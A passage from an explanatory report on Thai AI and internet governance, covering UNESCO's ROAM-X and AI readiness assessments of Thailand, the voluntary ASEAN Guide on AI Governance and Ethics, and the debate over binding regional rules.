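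The legal risk to Pirongrong may extend to the NBTC's work on AI. True Digital belongs to True Corporation, a telecom group that organised a seminar where AI regulation was a main topic, according to The Nation's *Does Thailand Need to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). After Pirongrong's conviction, an unnamed source at the NBTC told the Bangkok Post that she could face legal risks if she voted on any matter related to True. A dispute over how True uses AI in its phone services could be one such matter.

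Thai agencies may also have to defend themselves for doing too little. In June 2025 the Supreme Administrative Court agreed to hear a case brought by a user of a streaming television app over agencies' duties regarding such services, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thai Court Accepts Case with Implications for OTT Television Services* (2025). The ruling could set a precedent on consumer protection and advertising.

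## Applying UNESCO and ASEAN frameworks in the region

Before she became a regulator, Pirongrong helped apply an international framework to Thailand. From 2018 to 2020 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, assessed the country's internet. She collected the initial data with Arthit Suriyawongkul of the Thai Netizen Network. UNESCO's *Assessing Internet Development in Thailand*, a summary published in 2021, credits the final report to another expert, Simon Ellis. UNESCO also wrote that the conclusions did not represent anyone's personal opinion, so they can't be taken as hers.

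Thailand has since used two frameworks that deal with AI directly, one from UNESCO and one from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Like the internet assessment, neither is binding. Their influence depends on whether a country can adapt them to its own circumstances without making them too weak to matter.

### What UNESCO found about Thailand's internet

UNESCO's ROAM-X indicators cover human rights, openness, accessibility, multistakeholder participation and cross-cutting issues such as gender and children. Multistakeholder participation means that businesses, academics and civil society help shape internet policy alongside the government. Each category has themes, each theme has questions, and the indicators are the evidence that assessors collect to answer them. The Thai assessment used all 109 "core" indicators, out of 303 in total, and consists mainly of a written account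 of each category.

Data protection shows how an indicator leads to a recommendation. Under the privacy theme, assessors ask whether the law protects personal data and does so in practice. One indicator is whether the country has an independent data protection authority and what powers it has. In Thailand, academic and civil society studies suggested that the law defined privacy too loosely to protect it. The PDPA had been enacted but would not take full effect until June 2022. UNESCO therefore recommended that the government enforce the Act and strengthen the authority and independence of the office responsible for it.

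People have since begun to use the Act. UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) records that complaints to the data protection authority rose from 204 in the year to September 2023 to 616 the following year. It also cites a survey in which 87.8% of people knew of the Act but only 3.72% understood it well, which fits the low awareness of corporate data use that Pirongrong had measured a decade earlier. The Act became law before UNESCO published its advice, so it did not result from the assessment.

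UNESCO's findings on free expression were harsher. It found little systematic blocking of whole platforms outside periods of major unrest, but found censorship before and after publication. It recommended fewer restrictions on speech, including those in the lèse-majesté law, and a public-interest defence for journalists under the computer crime and cybersecurity laws. Internet freedom was still severely restricted in 2025, according to Freedom House's *Thailand*, whose three scores total 39 out of 100. The report also lists Pirongrong's conviction in the TrueID case.

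Access improved much more. In 2018, over 80% of people aged 15 to 34 used the internet, compared with less than 20% of those over 50. Use was lowest in the north, the north-east and the far south. UNESCO wanted training for older people, government services in minority languages such as Hmong and Karen, and subsidies for consumers rather than suppliers. It also said the NBTC's projects for disabled people had limited resources and offered outdated devices. By 2024, 89.5% of the population was online, and the gap between municipal and other areas was less than six percentage points.

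The quality of UNESCO's evidence probably doesn't explain the difference. The government already wanted more people online and had been paying for village broadband since 2017, whereas on lèse-majesté UNESCO was asking it to give up a power.

### Thailand's readiness for AI

In 2021, 193 countries adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a standard based on human rights, human dignity and protection of the environment. In the foreword to the Thai report, a UNESCO official writes that the Recommendation rests on the belief that light-touch regulation "is insufficient", but the Recommendation itself is non-binding. Its effect depends on national governments, and UNESCO designed the readiness assessment to find out whether they have the laws, institutions and skills to carry it out.

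NECTEC, a government research centre, led the work in Thailand, and the European Union funded it. The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a policy think tank, helped analyse the results and write the recommendations. More than 30 institutions answered surveys or gave interviews, and over 100 people attended a workshop in May 2025 to check the findings. UNESCO does not name Pirongrong in the acknowledgements. It says there that it could not list every contributor, but no other evidence suggests that she took part.

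The assessment has five dimensions, and UNESCO found gaps in all of them:

- **Legal and regulatory:** Thailand had no AI-specific law, and agencies did not have to check the AI they bought for risks to human rights.
- **Social and cultural:** Most government AI tools worked in Central Thai, which put speakers of other languages at a disadvantage. Agencies did not have to tell people when AI played a part in a decision.
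- **Scientific and educational:** Research spending was only 1.21% of GDP, and technical courses in AI far outnumbered courses in AI ethics.
- **Economic:** 18% of organisations used AI, while another 74% were still preparing to.
- **Technical and infrastructural:** Internet connections were fast and widespread, but Thailand had no established system for testing or certifying AI.

UNESCO also reports a shortage of 80,000 AI professionals, a figure from the higher education ministry. TDRI counted only 22,800 AI-related job advertisements in the year to March 2025. Even if all of those jobs were unfilled, they would account for less than a third of the reported shortage. The ministry may have been counting future needs, or jobs that employers fill without advertising.

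The evidence of a skills gap in government is more convincing. Only 0.5% of civil servants are technical staff. The state's digital academy trains only IT staff, and its courses leave out AI governance and ethics. An official who has to decide whether a hospital's diagnostic system is safe needs more than a general course in computing.

UNESCO made 22 recommendations and gave 14 of them high priority. These include a framework for assessing risky AI systems, testing facilities, AI training for officials and all four proposals on investment. UNESCO gave low priority to the right to object to an automated decision and appeal against it, even though the woman in the earlier example who was refused a phone contract would need that right. A guideline for government purchases of AI also ranked low. At present, a committee has to approve government computer projects that cost more than 100 million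 baht, but it considers only technical feasibility and cost.

A low ranking may mean a later deadline rather than less importance, since every high-priority item has a target date of 2026 and every low-priority item has one of 2030. A later date would make sense for a change to the PDPA, which has to go through parliament, but less sense for a purchasing guideline, which the government could issue by itself.

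One recommendation did move quickly, though UNESCO was probably endorsing a plan that the government already had. UNESCO proposed a national AI governance centre that would draw on the ETDA's expertise and might later serve the whole region. On 25 June 2025 Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra announced an AI Governance Practice Centre with a similar purpose, as The Nation reported in *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025). The announcement came a day before TDRI's *Thailand AI Readiness Assessment Report 2025* (2025), which summarises the assessment.

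### The ASEAN Guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. ASEAN wrote it mainly for organisations that develop or use "traditional" AI, such as systems that classify or predict, for commercial purposes. A shorter part contains advice for governments. The guide is voluntary and doesn't override national law.

The Guide has seven principles:

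- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

To apply these frameworks, a company sets up a body to oversee its AI, assesses the risk of each system and decides how closely people should be involved. For a high-risk use, such as deciding who gets a loan, a person might make the final decision. For a medium-risk use, a person might supervise the system and step in when something goes wrong. A low-risk system, such as one that recommends films, could run by itself.

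The company should also tell people when it uses AI and explain the system's decisions in simple terms. If the model is too opaque for that, ASEAN lets the company explain the effects of a decision or give other reasons to trust the system, such as proof that it gives the same result each time. Such proof would do little to reassure a customer, because a system can be consistently wrong.

ASEAN's drafters consulted the UNESCO Recommendation, and The Nation reports that it influenced the Guide. But the Guide's structure comes from Singapore's voluntary AI framework, which has the same four parts. Two of the Guide's six examples come from Singapore's government, and none comes from a Thai organisation.

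In 2025 ASEAN published an expanded edition on generative AI, this time for policymakers. It discusses six risks, including false information, deepfakes, copyright infringement and leaks of private data. Its recommendations cover nine areas, some of which the first edition had barely addressed, such as reporting incidents and tracing where a piece of content came from. It also includes a Thai example, the language model project ThaiLLM. ASEAN left the dangers of the most advanced models for later because they were not yet widespread in the region.

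Pirongrong does not appear to have commented publicly on the Guide or the UNESCO Recommendation. According to Thailand.go.th's *Thailand Joins Hands with ASEAN and UNESCO* (2025), the ETDA, ASEAN and UNESCO held a forum in Bangkok in October 2025 on the governance of digital platforms, a subject closer to her research.

### Should the region's rules stay voluntary?

Supporters of a voluntary guide usually argue that ASEAN's members are too different to share a law. Six of the ten had national AI policies in 2024 (ASEAN, 2024); Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar did not. Singapore alone had issued 25 governance initiatives. *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence*, an article from the UN Development Programme, also describes wide differences in digital readiness across Asia. A single law might be either unenforceable in Laos or too weak to add anything in Singapore.

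The size of the differences is less certain than their existence. The Nation reported that 60.9% of people in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 10.7% in Thailand. But another Nation article cited an ASEAN report that ranked Thailand first in the region for AI use. The two reports probably measured different things.

Following voluntary rules also takes capacity, however. A company that follows the Guide properly needs an oversight body, risk assessments, tests for bias and good records. A small firm in Laos might find it much easier to obey one short law, such as a duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Firms may also neglect optional rules. In Thailand, UNESCO found that few platforms, especially smaller ones, had adopted the digital ministry's AI ethics guidelines, and attributed this to a lack of requirements or incentives.

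Voluntary rules also don't stop people who intend harm. Criminals in Southeast Asia use cloned voices and deepfakes to run online scams. In 2023 the UN human rights office reported that gangs were forcing hundreds of thousands of people to work in scam operations. Because one country can't stop a scam run from another, Thailand signed agreements on the problem with Cambodia and Laos in 2024.

Critics of the Guide can therefore ask for binding rules against particular harms without wanting a regional version of the EU's AI Act. Singapore took this approach in 2024, when it banned realistic deepfakes of candidates during elections but kept its general AI framework voluntary.

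Vietnam went further when its National Assembly passed a comprehensive AI law in December 2025. The law took effect in March 2026 and sets stricter duties for riskier systems. Malaysia's government planned to bring an AI bill to parliament in 2026. Thailand was still drafting its own law, and in September 2026 Post Today covered a proposal to rely on existing laws first and set standards according to risk.

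Vietnam's law weakens the argument that capacity decides how a country regulates AI. If it did, Singapore should have been the first to pass a general law. A country's approach seems to depend at least as much on what its government wants from AI and how it usually governs. Vietnam has yet to show that it can enforce its law well, and poor enforcement would strengthen the case for voluntary rules.

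ASEAN can also make binding agreements. ASEAN (2026) had not yet concluded its Digital Economy Framework Agreement, but expected it to become the first binding regional agreement of its kind. Because it is an economic agreement, it may do more for companies that trade across borders than for someone who wants to challenge an automated decision. ASEAN's leaders set up a regional AI safety network in October 2025 to help put its AI plans into practice.

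### What gets lost in adaptation

The three instruments differ most in who judges the result:

| Instrument | Who assesses | What counts as evidence | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAM-X indicators | Outside researchers and UNESCO | Laws, statistics, published studies and interviews | Public criticism and recommendations |
| AI readiness assessment | A government research centre, TDRI and UNESCO | Laws, statistics, surveys, interviews and workshops | Public criticism and recommendations with target dates |
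| ASEAN Guide | The company that develops or uses the AI | The company's own risk assessments, tests and records | The company decides what to change |

None of them ever had legal force. An international framework can offer a standard that the country didn't write for itself and a public judgement on whether the country meets it.

UNESCO used all the core ROAM-X indicators in Thailand and adapted the evidence to local conditions, drawing on many sources in Thai. One of the two people who collected the initial data came from a group that campaigns against internet censorship. The published summary criticised the lèse-majesté law, which a government agency assessing itself would probably not have done.

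The readiness assessment was closer to the government. NECTEC belongs to the agency that helped write Thailand's national AI strategy, so it was partly assessing its parent agency's work. The diagnosis was still frank, and UNESCO stated that Thais have no explicit right to object to automated decisions. The priorities are weaker, because the target date for that right is four years later than the one for new data centres.

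The ASEAN Guide leaves out the most from UNESCO's Recommendation. The Recommendation says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but the Guide has no list of forbidden uses. The Guide also turns a standard for governments into advice for companies, so it gives governments no standard to meet, and companies that don't follow the advice don't have to disclose it.

A tougher Guide might not have won the support of ten governments with such different political systems. The Guide also gives regulators a shared vocabulary. According to UNESCO, the ETDA's AI governance guideline closely follows the Guide's principles, and a later law could make them binding.

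Regulators could restore some of the lost force without waiting for such a law. The Guide includes a template for assessing the risks of an AI system. If the NBTC asked telecom companies to complete it and publish the results, customers and journalists could compare the answers with what the companies do, and see which companies had refused.
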